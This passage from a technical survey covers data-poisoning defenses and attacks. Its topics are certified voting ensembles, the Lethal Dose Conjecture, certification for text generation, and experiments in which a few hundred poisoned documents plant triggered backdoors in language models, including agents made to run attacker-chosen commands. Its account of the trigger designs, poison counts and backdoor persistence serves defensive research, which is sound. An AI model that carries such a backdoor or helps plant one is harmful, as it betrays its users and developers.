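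Adding or deleting a training example changes one shard, and so at most one vote. At worst, that vote moves from the leading class to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two. A lead of at least 2k+1 votes therefore guarantees that the prediction stays the same after any k changes. The argument fails if a change in one shard can affect another model or if training depends on chance, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples in each shard and fix the random seeds.

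Suppose a million training examples are split into 1,000 shards, and for some input 620 models vote for one class and 300 for the next. After 159 examples are added or deleted, the leading class is still ahead by at least 461 to 459, but one more change could produce a tie. The certificate therefore tolerates 159 changes, or 0.016% of the data. Even a unanimous vote tolerates only about 500, or 0.05%. In general, if each shard holds n examples, the breakdown point of the guarantee is at most about 1/(2n).

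Replacement contamination halves these numbers. A rewritten example usually has a new hash, so rewriting can remove it from one shard and add it to another, which counts as two changes. The vote of 620 to 300 therefore tolerates only 79 rewritten examples.

The analyst can compute this certificate without clean data, which the 2017 certificate for support vector machines requires. If an adversary has already made at most 159 changes, the observed lead of 320 votes proves that the clean data would have produced the same prediction. This also holds for an input that contains a secret trigger phrase, because the certificate applies to whatever input the models receive.

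### A stable prediction can be wrong

The certificate does not guarantee that the prediction from clean data was correct. A program that labels every email as legitimate is perfectly stable, like the estimator that always returns 7. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) separates stability from correctness, and defines "prediction stability" without reference to the true label.

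Researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs for which the vote is both correct and certified against k changes. They can measure it only on labeled inputs. For a new input without a label, the certificate shows how stable the prediction is, but not whether it is correct. Certified accuracy is also calculated as if the adversary could choose a different set of k changes for each test input, which is pessimistic if the adversary must use the same poisoned dataset against all of them.

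The table gives Levine and Feizi's original results for handwritten digits (MNIST), German traffic signs (GTSRB) and small photographs in ten categories (CIFAR-10). The last column shows the number of added or deleted images at which certified accuracy is 50%.

| Dataset | Training images | Shards | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
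| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |

With more shards, an adversary has more votes to overturn, but each model is trained on less data. Digits are easy enough to classify that the majority vote is still accurate when each model is trained on only 20 images. On CIFAR-10, extra shards weaken the models so much that the certificates shrink, and the best result is 9 images in 50,000, or 0.018%.

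An adversary who can change only labels is easier to resist because the images remain trustworthy. For this case, Levine and Feizi let all the models share features learned from the whole dataset without its labels. With 1,000 shards, this raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 89.0% and the tolerance to 392 flipped labels.

### The cost on a larger dataset

Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested the method on a reduced-resolution version of ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. A single model trained on all the data was right 52.5% of the time. Splitting the data lowered accuracy to 35.9% with three shards and 18.3% with 16. With 16 shards, the method can certify a prediction against at most eight changed images.

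The vote was more accurate than a model trained on one shard, but the improvement was limited where the vote did well. Wang and Feizi therefore suggest that anyone planning such an ensemble train one model on a small fraction of the data, which takes little compute, and see whether its accuracy is acceptable.

Running time is less of a problem in training than in use. Models trained on less data can be smaller, and Wang and Feizi trained 16 narrower models in a total of 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for one full-width model. But every model has to process every input, so classifying the 50,000 validation images took 119 seconds instead of 15.

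The vote can resist more poisoned examples than the certificate covers, since one such example rarely gives an attacker full control of a model. Wang and Feizi put a black square on some training images and relabeled them to teach a model to assign any image with the square to one class. When the square was a single pixel and 1,281 images carried it, the attack succeeded 67% of the time against one model and 0.35% against a vote among 16. With a larger square on the same number of images, it succeeded about 99% of the time against both. Wang and Feizi attribute the protection to what they call poisoning overfitting, in which some attacks weaken when the training set shrinks, even if the share of poisoned examples stays the same. For such attacks, the number of poisoned examples matters as well as their share, as it does in experiments where about 250 documents were enough to poison language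 models of different sizes.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

A tolerance of 0.05% at best looks poor beside the breakdown point of a median, so it is natural to ask whether a cleverer defense could do much better. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, conjecture that it could not. Suppose that even the most data-efficient learner needs n clean examples to classify a given input reliably. According to the conjecture, no defense with N training examples can tolerate more than on the order of N/n poisoned ones. With that many changes on average, an adversary who knows the clean distribution can make the right answer no likelier than a random guess. (The conjecture excludes methods that ignore the training data.)

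If this conjecture is true, partitioning is optimal up to a constant factor. Splitting N examples into shards of n produces N/n models, each with a fair chance of being right. The correct class then leads by a constant fraction of the N/n votes, and the certificate tolerates up to half that many changes to the data. In the example with a million records, if a learner needs 1,000 examples, the conjectured limit is on the order of 1,000 changes, and the vote of 620 to 300 certifies the prediction against 159.

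Wang and colleagues proved the inverse relation for two simple tasks. In the first, the learner already knows which inputs belong together and only has to match k groups with k names. This takes about k clean examples, and an adversary can prevent it by poisoning a share of about 1/k. In the second, the learner has to memorize the labels of m unrelated inputs, which takes about m clean examples and fails at a poisoned share of about 1/m. In both tasks, as in the malicious-noise proof, the adversary can concentrate on the few examples relevant to a given input.

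Their third case has k classes with Gaussian data. They prove that learning takes at least on the order of k/Δ clean examples and that no defense works once the share of poisoned examples reaches the order of Δ/k. Δ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how much closer the input is to the nearest class center than to the second nearest. The two bounds are reciprocals, but they confirm the conjecture only if k/Δ clean examples are also enough. For small Δ, the learner needs more, about k/Δ², because the sampling error of a mean shrinks only with the square root of the sample size.

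A simpler example with noisy labels shows that the conjecture cannot hold for every task. Suppose people label a certain kind of image "cat" 51% of the time and "dog" 49%. A learner that takes the majority label needs about n = 4,100 clean examples to choose "cat" with 90% probability, so with N = 1,000,000 examples, N/n is about 240. But "cat" leads by about 20,000 labels in that sample, so an adversary has to add about 20,000 false ones. The ratio between these two numbers grows without limit as the labels approach an even split. This is a problem for the formula N/n, but partitioning still works, since a vote among shards of one image each would tolerate nearly 10,000 changes.

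The inverse relation does hold for the hardest distribution of inputs. Hanneke and colleagues study an adversary who knows the target input and may replace a share ε of the sample. If some rule in the learner's set makes no errors on clean data, the lowest error that any learner can guarantee is of order d·ε, where d is the set's VC dimension. To guarantee an error of r, a learner thus needs on the order of d/r clean examples and can tolerate a poisoned share of order r/d. If the adversary does not know the target, the lowest error that a learner can guarantee is of order ε.

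Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues showed in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) that when no rule is perfect, the unavoidable extra error is of order √(d·ε), up to logarithmic factors. Learning to within r of the best rule takes about d/r² clean examples, and the tolerable share of poisoned examples is about r²/d, so the two quantities are again inversely related. The learner has to randomize its predictions to reach this rate, because an adversary can force any deterministic learner to at least twice the error of the best rule, as Hanneke and colleagues had shown. The randomized guarantee holds even if the adversary sees the random bits before poisoning the data.

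The conjecture also matters in practice, because a learner that needs less data allows more shards. Wang and colleagues tested this by changing how training distorts images to create extra examples. They also lowered the learning rate, used smaller batches and trained for longer. At about the same accuracy, the vote tolerated roughly twice as many changes to the training data on CIFAR-10 and more than three times as many on the traffic signs.

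### Refinements of the vote

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) obtained larger certificates by splitting the data into smaller pieces and giving each piece to several models. The training sets then overlap but are as large as before, and there are more models. An added example affects several models, but some of them probably voted against the leading class already, so the example does less than the maximum damage. The share of test images certified rose by up to 3.1 percentage points on MNIST, 3.9 on CIFAR-10 and 4.8 on the traffic signs. A later method, Run-Off Election, also obtains larger certificates by adding a second round of voting.

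All these certificates assume that one changed example can turn a model's vote to any class. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption for flipped labels in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*. They first calculate how many flips it would take to turn each model's vote to each class. They then find the fewest flips that would overturn the ensemble's vote, which is a version of the knapsack problem that a computer can solve quickly.

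The first step is exact for networks so wide that a formula, the neural tangent kernel, describes their training. With such networks on CIFAR-10, ten shards tolerated 26.5% more label flips at the median than 1,000 shards did under the old certificate. A thousand shards may therefore be unnecessary, at least when the adversary can change only labels.

### Bounds on the training computation

An analyst can also avoid voting and bound how far an adversary could push the parameters of a single model. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) keeps a lower and an upper bound for every parameter throughout training. Each step bounds the gradient of every example over all parameter values that are still possible, allows for the worst effect of tampering with n examples, and widens the parameter bounds. The final bounds contain every model that training on a permitted version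 of the data could have produced. If the lowest possible score of the predicted class exceeds the highest possible score of every other class, no permitted change alters the prediction.

The certificate assumes that the adversary cannot affect the starting parameters, the order of the examples or settings such as the learning rate. Sosnin and colleagues distinguish "certified stable" predictions from "certified correct" ones, which must also match the true label.

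The simplest version, with separate bounds for each parameter, usually less than doubles the training time. On MNIST with flipped labels it took a few seconds, compared with about 20 hours to train 3,000 models for a vote, but the vote gave stronger guarantees at every number of flips tested. The separate bounds are loose because they let the adversary pick a different set of worst examples for each parameter, whereas a real adversary must pick one set for all parameters. The looseness grows over training, and Mohgaonkar and colleagues found that the bounds can become vacuous after a few steps when there are many classes.

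Optimization methods can track how the parameters depend on each other, but they are much slower. For a model with ten parameters, 128 training examples and one flipped label, they shrank the total width of the bounds from 340 to 15 but increased the running time from 2 seconds to 54 minutes.

The loose bounds are more useful for fine-tuning, when most of the network stays fixed. Sosnin and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a network that separates normal from abnormal retinal scans, in batches of 6,000 images. Their lower bound on accuracy stayed above the original network's accuracy until about 600 labels per batch (10%) could be wrong.

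### Text generated one token at a time

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and chooses each one based on those before it. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, explain why the old certificate cannot simply treat each token as a class. A certificate for the tenth token assumes that the first nine are fixed. If an adversary changes the second token, the models base all later votes on a different input, and the certificate for the tenth no longer applies. Voting on whole answers avoids this problem, but two models rarely write exactly the same long answer, so the votes are spread across many answers and none has a clear lead.

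Their remedy is to have all the models vote on one token, append the winner to the text and then vote on the next. If the adversary's budget is too small to change any token when the text before it is unchanged, the first token stays the same. The second vote then starts from the same text, so the second token also stays the same, and so on to the end. The certificate for the whole passage is the smallest of the certificates for its tokens.

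That guarantee, which Ghitu and Wicker call stability, rules out any change. It suits a laboratory instruction, where 2.2 grams instead of 2.3 may matter, but it is stricter than necessary for most answers. A reply about cleaning a kitchen may start with "You" or "To" without harm, as long as it does not recommend mixing bleach with ammonia. They therefore define a second guarantee, validity, which rules out only specified harmful outputs.

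Targeted Partition Aggregation computes how many votes an adversary has to change before a chosen token wins. The attack that needs the fewest changes moves votes from the leading token to the target. If the leader falls level with the runner-up before the target overtakes them, the adversary has to take votes from both, then from the third-placed token as well, and so on. Suppose 1,000 models split 620 to 300 between two harmless tokens, and a harmful one has 10 votes. The harmful token draws level with the leader only after 305 changes, at 315 votes each. The vote therefore certifies validity against 304 changes, but stability against only 159.

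In their largest experiment, Ghitu and Wicker used a language model with about a billion parameters to choose which of 150 software tools to call. They divided 50,000 training examples into 500 shards of 100 and fine-tuned a copy of the model on each. For the median test case, an adversary would have to add or delete at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to produce a different valid call, which is nearly the maximum for 500 models. The tolerated share is 30 times as high as in the example with a million records, mainly because a pretrained model can learn the task from 100 examples instead of 1,000. The ensemble called the right tool 67% of the time, up from 40% without fine-tuning. The certificate applies equally to the third of calls that were wrong.

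One model took 0.3 seconds to answer, and 500 models running in turn on one graphics processor took 150 seconds. With enough processors to run all the models in parallel, the time would fall back to 0.3 seconds. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made the ensemble up to six times as fast, but lowered its accuracy to 54% and the median tolerance to 163 examples.

Longer answers are harder to certify. In another experiment, Ghitu and Wicker trained 20 copies of a model on separate parts of a dataset of human preferences between pairs of answers. The table shows the average number of tokens they could certify for OLMo-1B, one of the three models they tested. In the last row, the adversary has to attack 100 prompts with the same k changes.

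| Guarantee | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability, ordinary vote | 6.1 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Stability, Run-Off Election | 8.1 | 3.7 | 0.8 |
| Validity against an unsafe answer, one prompt | 20.8 | 19.3 | 9.2 |
| Validity against an unsafe answer, 100 prompts | 26.1 | 25.0 | 22.9 |

With 20 models, an ordinary vote can certify a prediction against at most ten changes, so the budgets are tiny. Validity holds under many more changes than stability does, but it covers only the unsafe answer the analyst specified, so a harmful answer in different words needs a separate certificate.

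Ghitu and Wicker also ran a published attack that poisons 10% of the preference data so that the model inserts opinions about a chosen subject, such as Tesla or immigration. This is far more poison than any certificate covers, since every shard contains some. The ensemble still reduced the attack's success rate in every comparison. In the two worst cases, the rate fell from 48.9% to 5.7% and from 47.0% to 1.9%.

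These certificates cover only the data used for fine-tuning. All the copies start from the same pretrained model, so a poisoned document in the pretraining corpus can influence every vote. To extend the guarantee to pretraining, a developer would have to divide the corpus and pretrain a separate model on each part.

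## A language model pretrained on a corpus with a few poisoned documents

Developers pretrain language models on billions or trillions of tokens of mostly public text. Anyone can publish a web page, so a developer cannot rule out that a few documents come from an adversary. The contamination is additive because the adversary can add text but cannot delete other people's. The voting certificates do not cover pretraining, so the evidence comes from experiments. An experiment can only show that a model's tolerance is below some level, because if an attack fails, a better one of the same size might still succeed.

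The attacks in these experiments plant a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a rare phrase. Earlier researchers had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the corpus, for example 0.1%. Under that assumption, larger models are safer in practice because they train on more text, so the attacker has to plant more documents.

### The same count at four model sizes

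Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the assumption by pretraining 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. All four sizes were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently, and the two smaller sizes were also trained on half and twice that amount. The eight resulting combinations of model and corpus size ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions, and the researchers ran each of the 24 set-ups with three random seeds.

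The planted behavior was to produce gibberish after the trigger. To measure it, Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 clean passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. It is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so fluent text has low perplexity and gibberish has high perplexity. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

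The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and failed at every size with 100. With 250, the increase was above 200 by the end of training. Poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 420,000 tokens. The table shows this total as a share of the standard corpus.

| Parameters | Training tokens | 100 documents (attack failed) | 250 documents (attack succeeded) |
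|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0014% | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0004% | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.00012% | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00006% | 0.00016% |

The attack on the largest model succeeded with about a ninth of the share that had failed against the smallest.

The effect differed between model sizes. Charts from Anthropic, one of the organizations behind the study, show that 250 documents raised the final perplexity by about 240 in the smallest model and by 400 or more in the others. With 500 documents, all four ended between about 355 and 460. The runs with half and double the data are a better test of corpus size because only the amount of clean text changes. Perplexity began to climb in those runs after roughly the same number of poisoned documents, whatever the size of the corpus.

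### Other behaviors and fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues also resumed pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from its halfway point. This time the trigger made the model switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share between 0.1% and 5%, and the success rate again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. But when they packed many of those examples into the same training batch, it took more of them to teach the model the switch. They suspect that the number of separate updates on poisoned data matters too.

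Fine-tuning gave similar results. In one experiment, the trigger made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, and increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples required. For the language switch in GPT-3.5-turbo, the success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest.

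The count was not perfectly constant. Souly and colleagues fitted the GPT-3.5 results with the formula

success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^k),

where n is the size of the dataset and k the number of poisoned examples. According to this formula, a hundredfold increase in n raises the k needed for any given success rate by about five. They warn that other formulas could fit the same data.

Training settings matter more. With 1,000 examples in total, lowering a learning-rate setting from 16 to 1 raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. The behavior being taught also matters. In 161 fine-tuning runs in *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026), the number of poisoned examples again determined whether an agent learned a backdoor, but no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750.

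Clean data can make an attack stronger. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that a small poisoned set that failed to install a backdoor alone could install it reliably when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. Their explanation is that the clean examples help the model identify which feature of the poisoned ones goes with the unwanted behavior. In Huber's model, the worst-case damage never falls as ε grows, because a larger neighborhood contains the smaller one, but the damage from a particular set of bad records can.

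### How long the backdoor lasts

When Souly and colleagues trained the poisoned Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, the backdoor faded slowly. How quickly it faded depended on how they had spread the poison over the batches, but they compared only three cases and drew no general rule. In fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples after the poisoned ones brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero.

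Training against the behavior itself worked faster. After 100 examples of German questions with English answers, the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5-turbo was below 30%, and 2,000 such examples nearly removed the backdoor from Pythia. But the researchers knew which behavior they had planted, and a developer who does not know this cannot use the same method.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic safety training. They studied only simple behaviors and leave open whether more complex ones need more poisoned data. Their models had at most 13 billion parameters, and Anthropic says it is unclear how far the trend holds for larger models.

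### A percentage that shrinks as the corpus grows

If k poisoned documents are enough to produce a triggered behavior regardless of corpus size, then the breakdown point for that behavior in a corpus of N documents is at most k/N, which tends to zero as N grows. The sample mean behaves the same way with k = 1, but the median does not.

A tolerance measured as a percentage of one corpus can therefore be badly wrong for another. Suppose a developer finds that the 600-million-parameter model withstands 0.0014% poison and assumes the same percentage for the 13-billion-parameter model. In the larger model's corpus, 0.0014% is about 2,170 documents, almost nine times the 250 that the attack needed. If 250 documents were still enough in a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, they would make up one token in 24 million, but Souly and colleagues tested only far smaller corpora.

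The developer should state the tolerance as a count, together with the behavior and the training method. Likewise, the useful measure of a data filter is how many poisoned documents get through it, and not what share of the corpus they make up. (A vote among models trained on separate shards is different, because with shards of a fixed size the number of changes it tolerates can grow with the data.)

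### How average quality degrades

A backdoor concerns a few special inputs. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, asked instead how much poison harms a model on ordinary text. They pretrained models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on clean text with added poison, either gibberish or text that switches language, and compared each with a clean model of the same size and training schedule. They used larger poisoned fractions than backdoor studies do. Their measure is the relative increase in perplexity on clean text,

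Δ(ε) = (perplexity of the poisoned model / perplexity of the clean model) − 1.

Here a high perplexity means that the model predicts ordinary text badly. The results roughly followed a power law,

Δ(ε) ≈ C·ε^a,

where the exponent a was not a whole number and changed with model size and training time. The exponent determines how much a cleaner corpus helps. If ε falls by a factor of 100, the damage falls by a factor of 10,000 for a = 2, but only 100 for a = 1 and 10 for a = ½.

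The fractional exponent is surprising because smooth models give a = 2. For example, let the model have one parameter θ, with a loss of θ²/2 on clean data and (θ−1)²/2 on poison. The average loss on the mixture is

(1−ε)·θ²/2 + ε·(θ−1)²/2,

which is lowest at θ = ε. The poisoned model's loss on clean data is then ε²/2 instead of zero. The parameter moves in proportion to ε, but the clean loss is flat at its minimum, so a small move costs only the square of its length.

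Halder and colleagues prove this for any number of parameters. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the clean training loss at its minimum, G the same matrix for the loss on clean test data, and g the difference between the gradients of the poisoned and clean losses at that point. The parameters shift by about −ε·H⁻¹g, and the clean test loss rises by about

(ε²/2)·gᵀH⁻¹GH⁻¹g.

The proof assumes that the losses are analytic (equal to their Taylor series), that the clean training loss curves upward in every direction at its minimum, and that the clean test loss has its minimum at the same point. Under these assumptions, only whole-number powers of ε can appear.

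One way to get a fractional power is to combine heavy-tailed data with truncation. Suppose a learning method clips all values beyond a level τ. A low τ throws away information from rare, extreme clean examples, which causes an error of order τ^(−β). A high τ lets the poison pull harder, with an effect of order ε·τ^γ. The two are of the same size if τ is of order ε^(−1/(β+γ)), and the damage is then of order

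ε^(2β/(β+γ)).

If the chance of a clean value beyond u falls like u^(−q), then β is q − 1. With γ = 1, the exponent is 2 − 2/q, which is 1 for q = 2 and 1.5 for q = 4. The resulting powers, ε and ε^1.5, are the squares of √ε and ε^(3/4), the best possible errors for an average when the clean data have bounded variance or bounded fourth moments, respectively.

The exponent also depends on the number of examples per parameter. Halder and colleagues solve a regression model in which each example informs just one parameter. When there are many examples per parameter, the poison affects every parameter slightly, and the exponent is 2 − 2/q as before. If the number of examples per parameter stays fixed while ε shrinks, the poison misses most parameters but badly distorts the few it hits, and the exponent is q/(q+2). For q = 2 and 1% contamination, ignoring constants, the damage is 0.01 in the first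 case and 0.1 in the second. Simulations of the regression model agreed with both formulas.

The link to language models is less certain. Halder and colleagues suggest that limited training time acts as the truncation, because the model learns some directions in parameter space quickly and has barely started on others when training stops. They found the necessary heavy tail in one model with 168 million parameters, but describe the rest of the link as a hypothesis. The fractional exponent is weak evidence for the hypothesis, since the sum of a linear and a quadratic term can also look like a power between 1 and 2 over a limited range of ε. They caution that the law may not extend to very small ε, so it is not a reliable way to predict the effect of 0.00016% poison.

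### Why average quality hides a backdoor

Huber's model shows why a tiny ε can leave a language model's average quality almost unchanged and still determine what it does after a trigger. By the definition of the neighborhood, a language model that reproduces the contaminated distribution P′ perfectly gives every clean text at least 1−ε times its probability under P. Its perplexity on clean text is therefore at most 1/(1−ε) times that of a perfect model of P, an increase of no more than 1.01% at 1% contamination. Real models are not perfect, but this is why a small ε need not do much harm on average.

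Now consider only texts that contain the trigger. If they make up a share π of the clean data, and every poisoned document contains the trigger, then the poisoned share among them is

ε / (ε + (1−ε)π).

When ε and π are both one in a million, about half of the text containing the trigger is poisoned. If the trigger never occurs in clean text, π is zero and the poisoned share is 100% for every ε above zero. This is the extreme case of the rare slice, the kind of input that an average error bound does not protect. More clean text does not correct the behavior, because none of it shows what should follow the trigger. Whether the model learns the behavior then depends on the number of poisoned examples it sees, not on their share of the corpus.

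### Agents with poisoned pretraining data

Gibberish is easy to plant, but Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to plant a more dangerous behavior, making an agent that writes terminal commands run one chosen by the attacker. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poison. They then used only clean data to post-train the models into agents, in three stages: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, training on preferences between pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning on terminal tasks.

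They gave each agent 32 attempts at each of about 1,000 prompts and counted the attack as successful on a prompt if any attempt contained the malicious command. The table shows the average over three seeds for the more effective of two kinds of poison. A rare trigger is a string that hardly ever occurs naturally, while an ordinary one can appear in the user's own file paths.

| Trigger | Parameters | Pretraining | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning |
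|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| Ordinary | 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% |
| Ordinary | 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Rare | 0.6 billion | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% |
| Rare | 1.7 billion | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% |
| Rare | 4 billion | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

The backdoor mostly appeared during supervised fine-tuning, when the models first learned the format of a conversation, and later stages changed it little. With one attempt per prompt instead of 32, the ordinary trigger worked 50.9% of the time on the finished 4-billion-parameter agent. The less effective kind of poison, at the same 0.1%, had a success rate of only 3.2% with 32 attempts per prompt.

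Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, and the clean one averaged 58.3%. The finished agents almost never produced the malicious command on prompts without the trigger.

The main experiment cannot show whether the attack depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the corpus, because all three model sizes trained on the same amount of text with the same amount of poison. It does suggest that larger models are more susceptible. Hu and colleagues also tried fixed numbers of poisoned documents in corpora that grew with the model, and 250 documents had no effect at any size. Their documents were only about 200 tokens each, much shorter than those of Souly and colleagues, but using enough of them to match the total number of tokens made little difference. With 2,500 documents,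 or about 500,000 tokens, the rare trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts for the model with 4 billion parameters and on 0.1% for the model with 0.6 billion.

With 50,000 poisoned documents, the rare trigger worked on 0.6% of prompts at 0.6 billion parameters (a poisoned share of 0.07%), 20.8% at 1.7 billion (0.025%) and 0.8% at 4 billion (0.01%). The three success rates should be similar if only the number of poisoned documents mattered, and highest for the smallest model if only their share mattered. The results fit neither pattern, but each figure comes from a single run. In the main experiment, three runs of the same 4-billion-parameter set-up with the rare trigger ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%, so chance could account for much of the difference.

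These results therefore do not confirm the constant-count finding for agents, though they are too noisy to refute it. They do show that 250 is not a universal number. Post-training may be part of the reason, since Souly and colleagues measured their main attack on freshly pretrained models. Post-training nearly erased the backdoors in the one test of it that Souly and colleagues ran on pretrained models, although Hu and colleagues describe those backdoors as having survived it.

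## A prediction set calibrated on contaminated data

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered, replaces a model's single prediction with a set of answers that contains the truth with a chosen probability 1−α. The set may be a range of prices or a short list of diagnoses. The user needs no assumptions about the model or knowledge of its training to get this guarantee, but does need clean calibration data.

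The most widely used version is split conformal prediction. Suppose a model predicts house prices and α is 10%.

1. Fit the model on one part of the data.
2. Take n other examples, the calibration data, and compute a score for each that is higher the worse the model did. For prices, the usual score is the absolute error.
3. Sort the scores and take the one with rank (1−α)(n+1), rounded up. With 999 examples, this is the 900th smallest. Call it q.
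4. For a new house, report the predicted price plus or minus q.

For a classifier, the set contains every class whose score is at most q.

The proof assumes that the calibration examples and the new example are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Under exchangeability, the new house's score is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 possible ranks. The interval misses the true price only if that score is among the 100 largest, which happens at most 10% of the time.

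The argument does not depend on how good the model is. If somebody poisoned the training data, the interval may be very long, but it still contains the true value 90% of the time. Like a classifier's error bound, this coverage rate is an average, so it does not guarantee 90% coverage on rare subgroups.

### Coverage with bad calibration data

If some of the calibration data are contaminated, a new clean example is no longer exchangeable with them. Suppose a clerk fills in 50 missing sale prices with the model's own predictions. Those 50 examples have zero error, so q, the 900th smallest score overall, is only the 850th smallest of the 949 clean scores. The interval now misses a new price if its score is among the 100 largest of the 950 clean scores, including its own, which happens with probability 100/950, or 10.5%.

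No other choice of bad scores does more damage. A miss requires the new score to be among the 100 largest overall, and it is then also among the 100 largest clean ones. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, proved the general result that under Huber contamination the miss rate is at most

α / (1−ε),

even if every bad record comes from a different distribution. If they all come from the same Q, the bound also follows from the mixture inequality, because the interval misses a new draw from the contaminated distribution with probability at most α.

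An analyst who knows ε can restore the target by running the method at level α(1−ε) instead of α. For 5% contamination, the level is 9.5%, and q becomes the 905th smallest score. An upper limit on ε is enough, since overestimating ε only lengthens the interval. Zhang, Zhang and He (2026), in *Split Conformal Interval Length Under Huber Contamination*, show that the correction cannot be made smaller. For any level above α(1−ε), they construct a case in which all the bad scores are zero, as in the clerk's data, and clean coverage falls short once the calibration sample is large enough.

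Replacement contamination does more harm. An adversary who can read the calibration data can replace the 50 examples with the largest errors with examples whose error is zero. The 900th smallest error is then the 850th smallest of the original 999, and the miss rate is 15%, or α + ε. To restore 90% coverage, the analyst has to use the 950th smallest error as the threshold. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) also sets the threshold conservatively, so that coverage stays above 1−α under the worst attack within a stated budget.

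Calibration data can also go out of date gradually, without any distinct bad records. For independent examples, Barber and colleagues show that coverage falls by at most about twice the average total variation distance between the calibration examples and the new one. This bound covers many more situations but is much looser under Huber contamination. With α = 1% and ε = 5%, it limits the miss rate to about 11%, compared with 1.05% from the formula above. They also let the analyst give less weight to older examples. On Australian electricity data, the coverage of ordinary conformal intervals fell far below the 90% target for a long period, while weighted intervals stayed close to it.

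### The two breakdown points

Bad calibration data can also change the length of the interval. Let F(t) be the share of clean scores that are at most t, and G(t) the same share for bad scores. With plenty of data, q is the point where

(1−ε)F(q) + εG(q) = 1−α.

Since G(q) lies between 0 and 1, the clean coverage F(q) satisfies

(1−α−ε)/(1−ε) ≤ F(q) ≤ (1−α)/(1−ε).

The lower end, 1 − α/(1−ε), occurs when all the bad scores are zero, and the upper end occurs when they are all very large. For α = 10% and ε = 5%, clean coverage lies between 89.5% and 94.7%, so contamination can lower coverage by about half a percentage point or raise it by nearly five.

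Extra coverage makes the interval longer. The last column of the table gives the greatest possible length for an accurate model whose errors are Gaussian with standard deviation σ.

| Contamination ε | Lowest clean coverage | Highest clean coverage | Longest interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 3.3σ |
| 1% | 89.9% | 90.9% | 3.4σ |
| 5% | 89.5% | 94.7% | 3.9σ |
| 9% | 89.0% | 98.9% | 5.1σ |
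| 10% | 88.9% | 100% | Unlimited |
| 50% | 80% | 100% | Unlimited |
| 90% | 0 | 100% | Unlimited |

The length breaks down at ε = α. With 99 bad examples out of 999, the 900th smallest score is at worst the largest clean one. With 100 bad examples, only 899 are clean, so the 900th smallest score can itself be bad, and an adversary can make it as large as they like. The interval then always contains the true price but gives no information about it. (A classifier's set cannot grow without limit, but it can come to include every class.)

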